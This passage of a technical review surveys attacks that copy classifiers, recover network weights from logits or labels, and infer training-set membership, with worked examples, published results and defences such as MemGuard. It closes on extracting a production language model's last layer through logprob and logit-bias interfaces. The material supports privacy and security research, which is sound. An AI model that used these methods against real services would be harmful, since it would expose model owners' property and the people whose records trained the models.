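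On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, Shi and colleagues reached 70.0% with 1,000 labels, compared with 92.3% for the target.

Most of their copies' accuracy came from Stable Diffusion, however. On CIFAR-10, the copy was 80.6% accurate before the attacker sent any queries. Using 5,000 labels added only about one point, though this gain is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives 87% accuracy for 5,000 queries. The attacker must also know the class names, which *Knockoff Nets* didn't require.

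*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) is more sceptical about the value of scores. It compares copies trained on the target's scores, on its labels and on the true labels, and concludes that querying the target saves the attacker the work of labelling pictures but brings little other benefit. It also finds that further queries help less when the attacker already knows more about the task. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the test by Orekondy and colleagues, in which copies trained on labels did much worse than copies trained on full scores.

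## Recovering a network's exact weights from logits and from labels

A copy trained on a network's replies imitates its behaviour but has different weights. Cryptographers have pursued the stricter goal of calculating the target's own weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued that this is a code-breaking problem. Ciphers and neural networks both alternate secret linear steps with simple, publicly known non-linear steps. In both cases, the attacker sends inputs that differ slightly and uses the outputs to work out the secret, which is the key in a cipher and the weights in a network.

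Most of this work is about ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. A neuron is on when it outputs a positive number and off when it outputs zero. The network's output bends only where a neuron switches between on and off, and the position of the bend depends on that neuron's weights.

### Solving a small network from its logits

Here is a network with three neurons and one logit:

a = ReLU(3·x1 + 4·x2 − 5)

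b = ReLU(x1)

c = ReLU(x1 + 10)

logit = c − 2·b − a − 9

The label is "positive" if the logit is above 0. Neuron a switches on at the line 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 5, which was the decision boundary of the toy classifier h.

Suppose the attacker keeps x1 at 0.5 and raises x2 from 0 to 2. The logit stays at 0.5 at first, then falls by 4 for every unit of x2, ending at −4. The attacker measures the logit and its slope at both ends and extends the two straight lines until they meet at x2 = 0.875, which is where neuron a switches.

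To find the neuron's weights, the attacker takes a small step s from the bend in some direction u, and an equal step back:

(f(x + s·u) + f(x − s·u) − 2·f(x)) / s

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, explain why this works. The parts of the network that don't bend here cancel out, and what remains is proportional to the size of the neuron's weight along u. With s = 0.1 and a logit of 0.5 at the bend, the attacker gets these results:

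| Direction | Logit one step forward | Logit one step back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −3 |
| x2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| x1 and x2 together | −0.3 | 0.6 | −7 |

The first two rows show that the weights' sizes are in the ratio 3 to 4. The third shows that they have the same sign, because with opposite signs the result would have been −1. The attacker still doesn't know whether the weights are (3, 4) or (−3, −4), since both put the bend on the same line. Researchers call the weights, known except for their scale and overall sign, the neuron's signature. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can make up for it.

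The full attack recovers one layer at a time:

1. Collect many bends and calculate a candidate signature at each one.
2. Group the bends with matching signatures, which probably belong to the same neuron.
3. Find each neuron's sign, meaning the side of the bend on which it is on.
4. Calculate the recovered layer's output for any input, and treat the next layer as the new first layer.

The last step, called peeling off the layer, is necessary because a deeper neuron's bend changes direction wherever it meets an earlier neuron's bend. In the space of the previous layer's outputs, the bend is straight. The output layer has no ReLU, so an attacker can recover it by querying a few random inputs and solving a set of linear equations.

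Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 (about 0.00000003) on any input. Finding each neuron's sign was the bottleneck because, for most networks, the attack had to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 of them.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this bottleneck with a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, not exponentially. The method compares how fast the output changes on the two sides of a bend. In the small network, raising x2 has no effect below the bend and lowers the logit above it, so neuron a must be on above the bend. In a deep network other neurons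 interfere, so the attacker compares slopes at many bends and takes the majority result. The method took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer for a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

These attacks assume logits with 64-bit precision, or about 16 significant digits. Unrounded softmax scores should also work, because ln(p1/p2) is the difference between two logits and bends in the same places. Rounding to a few decimals would be a serious obstacle, because the bends in a deep network lie close together, so the attacker must take tiny steps, and the formula then subtracts numbers that are almost equal.

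### Looking for corners in the decision boundary

An attacker with only labels wouldn't notice the bend at (0.5, 0.875), because the label is "positive" on both sides. The label changes at (0.5, 1), where the logit crosses zero but no neuron switches. The attacker could find that point by bisection but would learn little about any single neuron from it.

An attacker can learn more from the shape of the whole boundary. In the small network, the "positive" region is a vertical strip between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, whose top edge has corners at (1, 0.5), (0, 1.5) and (−1, 2). The boundary is straight except at these corners, where it meets the line on which a neuron switches. Neuron a causes the first and third corners, so it switches on the line through them, 3·x1 + 4·x2 = 5. An attacker who locates these two corners using only labels can therefore recover the neuron's signature.

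Work on extraction from labels goes back to 1991, but Chen and colleagues published the first attack that recovers a functionally equivalent ReLU network from labels alone in 2024. They showed that an attacker can recover all the weights of a network with n neurons from n + 1 particular patterns of neurons being on or off. Their attack finds points on the decision boundary with these patterns and works out the linear function that applies at each. It took a few hours on one processor core for networks with up to 100,000 parameters. None of these networks had more than four neurons, so nearly all of the parameters in the largest must have been weights on the inputs. The attack also had to guess the signs, which takes exponential time, and it worked only with two classes.

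Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a polynomial-time method for any number of classes. To find a corner, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a boundary point, then find a second one nearby.
2. Continue in a straight line through the two points until the boundary turns away.
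3. Find the boundary's orientation just before and just after the turn, with one bisection for each input feature.
4. Calculate where the two flat pieces meet.

With three inputs, the two pieces of the boundary meet along a line instead of at a corner. The points where the neuron switches form a plane that contains this line, but the plane could be at any angle around it. A second line from the same neuron, elsewhere on the boundary, fixes the angle. Unrelated lines hardly ever share a plane, so if two lines do, the attacker can conclude they come from the same neuron. The same test works with thousands of inputs.

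With only labels, the attacker can't measure how fast the output changes, so they find a neuron's sign by measuring distances along the decision boundary. They start at the bend the neuron causes and move away from it, once on each side, until they reach the next bend caused by a later layer. That bend tends to come sooner on the side where the neuron is on, because its changes reach the later layers. A single comparison can easily be wrong. If only 55% of comparisons favour the correct side, the attacker needs about 1,000 to be 99% confident.

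The test network classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had 935,370 parameters, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The earlier label attack would have needed about 2^256 steps. On a 256-core machine, Carlini and colleagues recovered the signatures in about 16 hours and the signs in an estimated 8.5 hours.

However, this was a proof of concept that relied on access to the network's internals. The program calculated the boundary's orientation from the true weights instead of by bisection, so the test doesn't show how many queries a real attacker would need. It attacked each layer as if the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly. It also skipped sorting the bends by neuron, which the researchers expected to take weeks.

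That estimate may have been optimistic. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed the sorting on a sample of bends from a network of the same shape and estimated that sorting 100,000 bends for the first layer alone would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their own method, which calculates an approximate signature for each bend and checks which signatures point in the same direction, recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.4 hours.

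### Neurons that never switch off

All these attacks require the attacker to detect where each neuron switches on or off. In the small network, neuron c switches on when x1 rises above −10, but the decision boundary has no corner at x1 = −10, so an attacker who sees only labels can't find c. A copy without c would have the logit −2·b − a − 9, which is always negative, so it would label every input "negative".

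Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that trained networks contain persistent neurons, which are almost always on, and dead neurons, which are almost always off. Dead neurons don't hinder the attack, because the attacker can replace them with zero.

They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). For each layer, they measured how often the least active neuron was on and how often the most active one was off. Both rates fell exponentially with depth. The share of a neuron's bends that the label attack found was roughly proportional to how often the neuron switched. An attacker would therefore need exponentially many queries to find the rarest bends in deep layers, which contradicts the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time.

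When the researchers left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer, the weights they calculated for the tenth layer were slightly wrong. Collecting more bends of other neurons reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off without disappearing.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that ReLU doesn't change the output of a neuron that is always on. In the small network, c is x1 + 10, so the logit can be written as x1 − 2·b − a + 1. The attacker no longer has to find c, only the effect of x1 on the logit. In a deeper network, the attacker looks at bends caused by the next layer and solves simultaneously for the weights on the neurons already recovered and the weights that pass through the persistent neurons from the layer before.

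If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only mixtures of their weights, which are enough to reproduce the output as long as the neurons stay on. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the angles between the recovered mixtures and the true weights were only around 10^−8. These tests assumed that the attacker could locate bends without any numerical error.

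The objection is stronger against exact recovery than against a useful copy. If n neurons each leave their usual state on at most a share ε of inputs, the copy can be wrong on at most a share nε of inputs. A neuron that hasn't switched in a billion queries will therefore rarely cause an error. Ito and colleagues point out that an attacker with logits can't see a persistent neuron switch either, and faces the same errors in later layers as an attacker with only labels.

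### A complete attack on trained networks

In an update to their paper, Carlini and colleagues carried out the first complete label attack without inside access. They recovered a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Instead of training this network, they had chosen its weights so that the weight vectors were at right angles to each other and each neuron was on for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues argue that these choices make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

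In September 2026 they presented a complete attack on trained networks, using a new way to find signs. A neuron's weights help to determine the boundary's orientation only where the neuron is on. At the corner (1, 0.5) of the small network, the slopes of the logit are (−1, 0) on the side where neuron a is off and (−4, −4) on the side where it is on. The second pair is (−1, 0) minus the neuron's weights (3, 4). An attacker who sees only labels knows the direction of these slopes but not their size. Over many bends, the angle between the signature and the boundary's orientation varies more on the side where the neuron is on, which reveals the sign. This takes no new queries, because the attacker has already measured these orientations to find the signatures.

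On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new method used 50 bends per neuron and found the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested, compared with 337 for the older method of walking along the boundary. A further check corrected the new method's remaining four. The test used error-free signatures and earlier layers, so it measured only the sign step.

The complete attack had to handle its own numerical errors, and it targeted much smaller networks, which were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Deeper layers caused most of the difficulty. Bends from a later layer could look like bends from the layer being recovered, and some weights were hard to recover because the neuron before them was nearly always off at the relevant bends. The attack tested suspicious signatures by checking whether the boundary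 bent where they predicted, and used cross-layer extraction for weights it couldn't reach directly.

It recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on 100,000 inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
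| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

Gaussian inputs look like noise, so these figures don't measure agreement on real digits or clothes. Collecting bends took nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. At the lowest price Google charged in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, recovering one of the smaller networks would have cost about $2.7 million, far more than training a digit classifier.

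### Convolutional networks and unknown designs

Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. A kernel has far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, and bends at different positions all help reveal the same weights. Chen and colleagues used both facts in the first attack using only labels on convolutional networks with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

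A label-only attack recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic small network, with 2.1 billion queries. That is about 13 times the 164 million queries that an earlier attack on the same design needed with logits. The label-only attack's largest error in any weight was smaller, at 2^−36 compared with 2^−27. It also used a newer method, so the factor of 13 may understate the advantage of logits.

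Until 2026, these attacks generally assumed the attacker knew the number of layers and neurons. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption for fully connected networks, using logits. In their attack, the attacker guesses a layer's width, starting from 1, and tries to recover the next layer's weights. If the guess is too large, the recovered weight vectors end in a run of zeros, one for each extra neuron.

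*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the convolutional layers of image networks. Each neuron in these layers takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The size of the non-zero patch gives the size of the kernel, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives how far the kernel moves at each step. Bends in the logits and corners in the decision boundary give the same weight vectors, so the method works with either logits or labels. It identified the design of every network tested, in both settings, with only a few extra queries.

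### How far apart logits and labels are

Complete attacks using only labels have targeted much smaller networks than attacks using logits, and have needed many more queries. Attacks using logits have reached networks with 1.2 million parameters. A label test reached 935,370 parameters, but it required access to the target network's internals.

| Reply | Target | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
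| Logits | Small fully connected network | 4,000 | 370,000 |
| Logits | Digit classifier, one hidden layer | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Logits | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | about 2,600 | 164 million |
| Label | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | about 2,600 | 2.1 billion |
| Label | Digit classifier, four hidden layers of 16 | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion |
| Label | Digit classifier, six hidden layers of 16 | about 14,100 | 106 billion |

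Only the two LeNet-5 rows have the same target. The networks in the other rows differ in depth as well as size, and depth makes extraction harder in both settings.

Many of the extra queries needed with labels go to measuring the orientations of bends. With logits, this takes a few queries per input feature at each bend, whereas with labels it takes a bisection per feature on each side of the bend. The attacker using labels also has to find bends that lie on the decision boundary, which are a tiny fraction of all bends. The recovered weights can be as precise as those from logits, apart from properties that can never be determined from labels, such as the overall scale of the logits.

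Both kinds of attack also rely on conditions that real services rarely meet. The attacker must be able to send arbitrary real numbers as inputs, to many decimal places. An image service that accepts only whole colour values from 0 to 255 would stop a bisection along one colour value after eight steps. The network must also calculate with high precision, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer and make the bends harder to locate. Finally, the network must be piecewise linear, which most language models aren't, although attackers have recovered the last layer of some language models from token probabilities.

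## Membership inference with confidence scores and with labels

An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data without having the model's weights or a good copy of the model. Models usually give higher confidence scores to records they were trained on, and an attacker who sees the scores can look for this difference with a single query.

### Shadow models

A score of 0.97 means little until the attacker knows which scores are typical for members and which for non-members. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models, which are surrogate models whose training data the attacker knows:

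1. Collect records similar to the target's training data and train several shadow models on them, each time holding some records back.
2. Query every shadow model with its own training records and with the records held back. Mark the confidence vectors "in" or "out".
3. Train an attack model for each class to tell the "in" vectors from the "out" vectors.
4. Query the target once with the record in question, and pass the confidence vector to the attack model for the record's true class.

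One target model sorted shoppers into 100 styles by which of 600 products they had bought. Google's service trained it on 10,000 records, and it classified 99.9% of these correctly but only 65.6% of new ones. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against this model and 74% against one from Amazon's service, compared with 50% for guessing.

The attacker doesn't need any records similar to the training data. Shokri and colleagues started from random records and kept changing them until the target model assigned them to a class with enough confidence, which took 156 queries per record on average. They then trained shadow models on these synthetic shopping records and used them to attack the Google model. About 90% of the records the attack identified as members were members, but it found only 53% of all members. The search compares confidence scores after every change, so it wouldn't work in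 this form with labels alone.

Shokri and colleagues also tested less detailed replies as a defence, on networks they had trained themselves. They used two datasets, each with 100 classes. One consists of hospital stays in Texas, which the network sorted by the patient's main procedure.

| Reply | Attack accuracy, shopping data | Attack accuracy, hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 92% | 83% |
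| All scores, three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| Top class with its score | 89% | 82% |
| Label | 66% | 73% |

Rounding and truncating reduce the attacker's success by at most three points. Most of the signal is probably in the top score, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.62, for example, is still visible at one decimal.

Removing the scores altogether made a much larger difference. On the shopping data, the label attack flagged 99% of members, but only 60% of the records it flagged were members, so it also flagged about 66% of non-members. The network classified 66% of new records correctly, so the attack model had apparently learned little more than to flag every record the network got right. On the hospital data, it flagged about 46% of non-members, although the network classified 55% of new records correctly, so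 there the attack must have used more than whether the network was right. Shokri and colleagues point out that the network's mistakes also help distinguish members from non-members, because the two groups tend to end up in different wrong classes.

### The gap attack

An attacker can apply that simple rule without any shadow models: call a record a member if the model gets its label right, and a non-member otherwise. The rule goes back to Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues named it the gap attack. When half of the tested records are members,

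attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of its training records and 70% of new records. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the gap attack correctly identifies 990 members and the 300 non-members that the model misclassifies. It is therefore right about 1,290 of the 2,000 records, or 64.5%, which matches the formula.

Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version. They defined an attack's advantage as the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags, and showed that this rule's advantage equals the gap between the model's training and test accuracy, which is 29 percentage points here. Anyone who knows both accuracies can therefore calculate how much a single label reveals about membership on average.

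A small gap doesn't guarantee privacy, though. Yeom and colleagues describe a dishonest supplier whose training software makes a model reveal membership through its labels. For each training record, the software uses a secret key to generate a few extra inputs with arbitrary labels, and trains the model on those too. An accomplice who knows the key can regenerate the extra inputs for any person's record and check, without seeing any scores, whether the model returns the matching labels. With ten classes and three extra inputs per record, a non-member would pass this check by chance about once in 1,000 times. In their tests, convolutional networks learned the extra records with very little loss of accuracy.

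### Noise in the confidence vector

Since the attack model is itself a classifier, a provider can try to fool it. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, built a defence on this idea that leaves the target model unchanged and alters only its replies:

1. The provider trains its own attack model, which estimates from a confidence vector how likely the record is to be a member.
2. For each query, the provider looks for the smallest change to the confidence vector that brings this estimate to 50%. The top class must stay the same, and the scores must still add up to 1.
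3. The provider applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.

For example, MemGuard might change the scores (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The distortion is the sum of the three changes, 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.14 = 0.84, out of a possible 2. With a budget of 0.42, the provider would apply the change half of the time. If it decided separately for each query, an attacker could send the same record many times, see both vectors, and use their frequencies to work out which was true. MemGuard derives the random decision from the input, so that a repeated query always gets the same reply.

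Jia and colleagues tested the defence on a network that sorted people by the places they had visited. The best attack was 81.1% accurate without the defence, but no attack they tried did better than guessing once the defence distorted the scores by about 0.8 on average. Two of the attacks tried to counter the noise, one by rounding the scores to one decimal place and the other by training the attack model on noisy score vectors.

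Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, objected that MemGuard should be tested against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who knows about MemGuard can apply it to the shadow models and then choose cutoffs that suit the altered scores. Song and Mittal did this with a simple attack that flags a record as a member if the score of its true class exceeds a cutoff for that class. The table compares this attack with one that only checks whether the predicted label is correct.

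| Data | Attacks reported for MemGuard | Adapted confidence attack | Label right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Hospital stays | 50.3% | 74.1% | 74.2% |

The adapted attack did better than guessing, contrary to MemGuard's claim, but it gained almost nothing from the scores beyond what the label revealed. MemGuard had removed most of the extra information in the scores. Without the defence, the most accurate attacks reached 81.1% on the location data and 79.4% on the hospital data, so MemGuard lowered the best attack accuracy by 12 and 5 points respectively.

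An attack that used only the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes, fell to 52.1% and 54.6%. Entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct, so this attack couldn't use the model's mistakes. The attacks that Jia and colleagues had tried did even worse, at about 50%, while an attack using the label alone would have reached 68.7% and 74.2%.

### Distance as a replacement for the score

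The gap attack treats all correctly classified records alike. In 2021, two teams distinguished between these records by measuring how much each one had to change before the model changed its label. This distance to the decision boundary can substitute for a confidence score, and the teams expected it to be larger for members.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured an input's distance to the decision boundary with HopSkipJump, a search method from the evasion literature, or estimated it from noisy copies of the input. For images, they added an attack that needs fewer queries. The attacker queries slightly rotated or shifted copies and records which ones the target classifies correctly. An attack model trained on a shadow model then predicts membership from that pattern. Three queries are enough for rotations, while one-pixel shifts need five, one for the original and one for each direction.

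The next table compares their attacks on undefended models. The label-only column shows results from the boundary search for the two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and from the noise attack with 10,000 queries per record for the other datasets. The Adult dataset consists of census records in two classes.

| Data | Gap attack | Confidence attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
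| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchase (shopping) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the attack's success came from overfitting so severe that an attacker could exploit it with a single label per example. The gap attack's 83.5% accuracy implies a 67-point gap between training and test accuracy, as in a model that classifies all its training images correctly but only a third of new ones. Using distance added 4.5 points to the gap attack's accuracy. The Purchase result is stronger evidence that making many label queries helps, because the noise attack was 20 points more accurate than the gap attack there.

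On Adult, an attack using 10,000 noisy copies of each record did no better than the gap attack. Confidence scores added only 1.2 points, so a distance estimate had little to recover. Adult has only two classes, so a confidence vector amounts to a single number. Shokri and colleagues gave this as a possible reason their own attack on an Adult model failed, along with the model being barely overfitted.

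When Choquette-Choo and colleagues applied MemGuard to the Purchase model, the confidence attack fell from 86.1% to 50.0%, while the noise attack stayed at 87.4%. They had tuned the confidence attack on shadow models without MemGuard, so the fall exaggerates the protection, as Song and Mittal had shown. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend checking defences with the gap attack. If a confidence attack does much worse than the gap attack, the defence has probably only hidden the scores.

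The label attacks beat the confidence attack on Purchase and MNIST only because they sent up to thousands of queries per record, while the confidence attack used only the scores for the record itself. An attacker with scores could send the same noisy copies and learn at least as much from each. The same applies to an attack that combined boundary distance with shifted copies and reached 89.2% on CIFAR-100. Choquette-Choo and colleagues didn't test an equivalent attack with scores, but expected it to do about as well.

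On CIFAR-10, the boundary search matched the confidence attack after about 2,500 queries per record, at an estimated cost of $0.25. The combined attack beat all the others with about 12,500 queries. Even with fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks were 4 percentage points more accurate than the gap attack. The target model had only 2,500 training images, and all the attacks became weaker as the training set grew.

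Querying altered copies of a record sometimes gives the attacker information that the original record's score doesn't contain. Developers often train image models on shifted copies of each picture to reduce overfitting. In one test, training with shifts of up to five pixels raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and made the confidence and boundary attacks less accurate. But the attack that queries shifted copies became more accurate, and it did better than the confidence attack had done on the model trained without shifts. The model had also overfitted to the shifted copies that the attacker was querying.

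Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also tested a boundary attack, along with a transfer attack that never queries the target model with the record being tested. In the transfer attack, the attacker has the target label similar images, trains a shadow model on those labels, and computes the record's loss on the shadow model. Records from the target's training data tended to have a lower loss, even though the shadow model wasn't trained on them.

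They measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the most overfitted of their six CIFAR-10 models, the transfer attack reached 0.94 and the gap attack 0.815. On CIFAR-100 and a face dataset, where they had fewer images for the shadow model relative to dataset size, the transfer attack was no better than the gap attack.

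The boundary attack needs no similar images. On the same CIFAR-10 model, HopSkipJump had to change members by 1.08 on average to flip the label, but non-members by only 0.11. After 131 queries the AUC was 0.82, and on the corresponding CIFAR-100 model it was 0.93. The attack stopped improving after about 2,500 queries, roughly the number at which Choquette-Choo and colleagues had matched the confidence attack. To choose a cutoff without real images, Li and Zhang measured the distances for 100 images of random noise, which are certainly not members. Any cutoff between the 30th and 80th percentile of these distances worked well.

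### What average accuracy hides

All these results are averages over members and non-members, which may not show whether any single claim of membership is reliable. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

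A simple score-based attack, which flags every record whose loss is below a cutoff, was 60% accurate overall on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently classified as members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies, and the FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. With the FPR capped at 0.1%, the loss attack identified no members. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

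The gap attack also does badly by this measure. Its FPR equals the model's test accuracy, because it infers membership whenever the model classifies a record correctly. For the model with 70% test accuracy, it misidentifies 70% of non-members as members, and it has no cutoff that an attacker could adjust to lower that rate.

A single cutoff for all records fails because some records are easy. A clear photograph of a car has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while an odd photograph has a low loss only if it did. Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), gives each record its own standard of comparison:

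1. Train shadow models, some with the record in their training data and some without it.
2. Calculate the record's loss on each, and fit one normal distribution to the losses of the first group and another to those of the second.
3. Calculate the record's loss on the target, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio points to a member.

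Suppose the odd photograph's loss averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3 when a model has trained on it, and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8 when it hasn't. A loss of 0.4 on the target model is then about 500 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The photograph of the car might have a loss of 0.01, but if that is typical whether or not a model has trained on it, the ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. The simple loss attack would rank the car as the more likely member because its loss is lower.

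LiRA found about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks, and it remains a standard baseline. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) ranks it as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) repeats the warning that attacks that judge every record by the same standard mostly identify non-members.

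The original LiRA uses the model's confidence in the true class, which a label doesn't reveal. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) extends its analysis to other kinds of output, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks could work at low false-positive rates.

### One query per record

In *OSLO*, Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found that earlier label-only attacks had the same weakness as the loss attack. On a CIFAR-100 model, the best of them detected 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, and 0.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. These attacks flag every record whose distance from the decision boundary exceeds a single cutoff. Some non-members are far from the boundary simply because they are easy to classify, so using thousands of queries to measure distances precisely doesn't prevent these false positives.

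Wu and colleagues (2024) had already reduced the number of queries with an attack called YOQO ("you only query once"). But according to Peng and colleagues, its design doesn't let the attacker reduce false positives by accepting more missed members, so it doesn't work at low FPRs either.

OSLO, short for "one-shot label-only", also sends one query per record, but the attacker can adjust how hard the test is:

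1. Train surrogate models of several designs on data similar to the target's. Use some to calculate gradients and the others, called validation models, as a check.
2. Change the record in small steps that make the first group misclassify it. Stop as soon as the validation models' confidence in the true class falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Send the altered record to the target. If the label is still correct, call the record a member.

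The attacker uses the validation models, which didn't train on the record, to find how large a change makes such a model misclassify it. If the target still labels the record correctly after a change that large, it probably trained on the record. A photograph that is easy to classify gets a larger change than an unusual one, so each record has its own standard, as in LiRA. Lowering the threshold makes the changes larger, so the attack produces fewer false positives but misses more members.

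On the CIFAR-100 model, OSLO found 18.9% of members at an FPR of 1% and 6.7% at 0.1%. The second figure is less certain because Peng and colleagues tested 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to one false accusation. The next table shows the highest precision (the share of accusations that are correct) each attack reached on a CIFAR-10 model while still finding more than 1% of members. QEBA is another boundary search.

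| Attack | Queries per record | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | none, after labelling the shadow data | 60.9% |
| Noisy copies | about 700 | 61.3% |
| HopSkipJump | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
| Shifted or rotated copies | about 10 | 69.2% |
| QEBA | about 6,000 | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

The standard for each record accounts for most of this improvement. When Peng and colleagues removed the validation models and changed every image by up to 8/255 per pixel, the attack identified 20.1% of members but wrongly labeled 13% of non-members as members. Sending the target model several altered versions of each image instead of one hardly helped.

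OSLO needs fewer queries to the target, but the attacker has to train several surrogate models locally. In the main tests, the surrogates had as many training images as the target, from the same source. The surrogates don't need to match the target's design. Precision on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% when they differed from the target in both design and training algorithm.

These precision figures assume that half of the candidates are members, which is rarely true outside a test. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data. At an FPR of 1%, with OSLO's CIFAR-100 rates, the attacker would correctly identify about 19 members and wrongly flag 99 other people. The best earlier label-only attack would find about 3 members with the same number of false positives. At an FPR of 0.1%, OSLO would find about 7 members and wrongly flag about 10 other people.

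Peng and colleagues compared OSLO only with other label-only attacks, so their tests don't show how many more members an attacker with scores would have found at the same FPR. More recent label-only work targets language models, where the attacker sees only generated text. Examples are *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026).

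## Language models: token probabilities and the limits put on them

A language model is also a classifier. It takes a text as input, and its classes are the possible next tokens, which may number 100,000. To write a reply, the service picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The service therefore has a complete confidence vector for every token of the reply, and the provider decides how much of each vector to send.

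Services usually report logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 0.88 is a logprob of −0.13. From most to least detailed, an interface can return:

- the logits of all tokens in the vocabulary
- the logprobs of the k most likely tokens
- the logprob of the chosen token only
- the chosen token without any number, which is plain text

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reviewed commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and knew of none that returned all the logits, but many let clients change them. The client can give a token a number, called a logit bias, which the service adds to the token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens per request. A bias of −100 normally bans a token and 100 normally forces it, so a developer can, for instance, restrict the model to "yes" and "no".

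### How logits reveal the last layer

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers condense the text into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and the model multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row per token:

logits = W · hidden vector

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. The smallest Llama model that Carlini and colleagues mention computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

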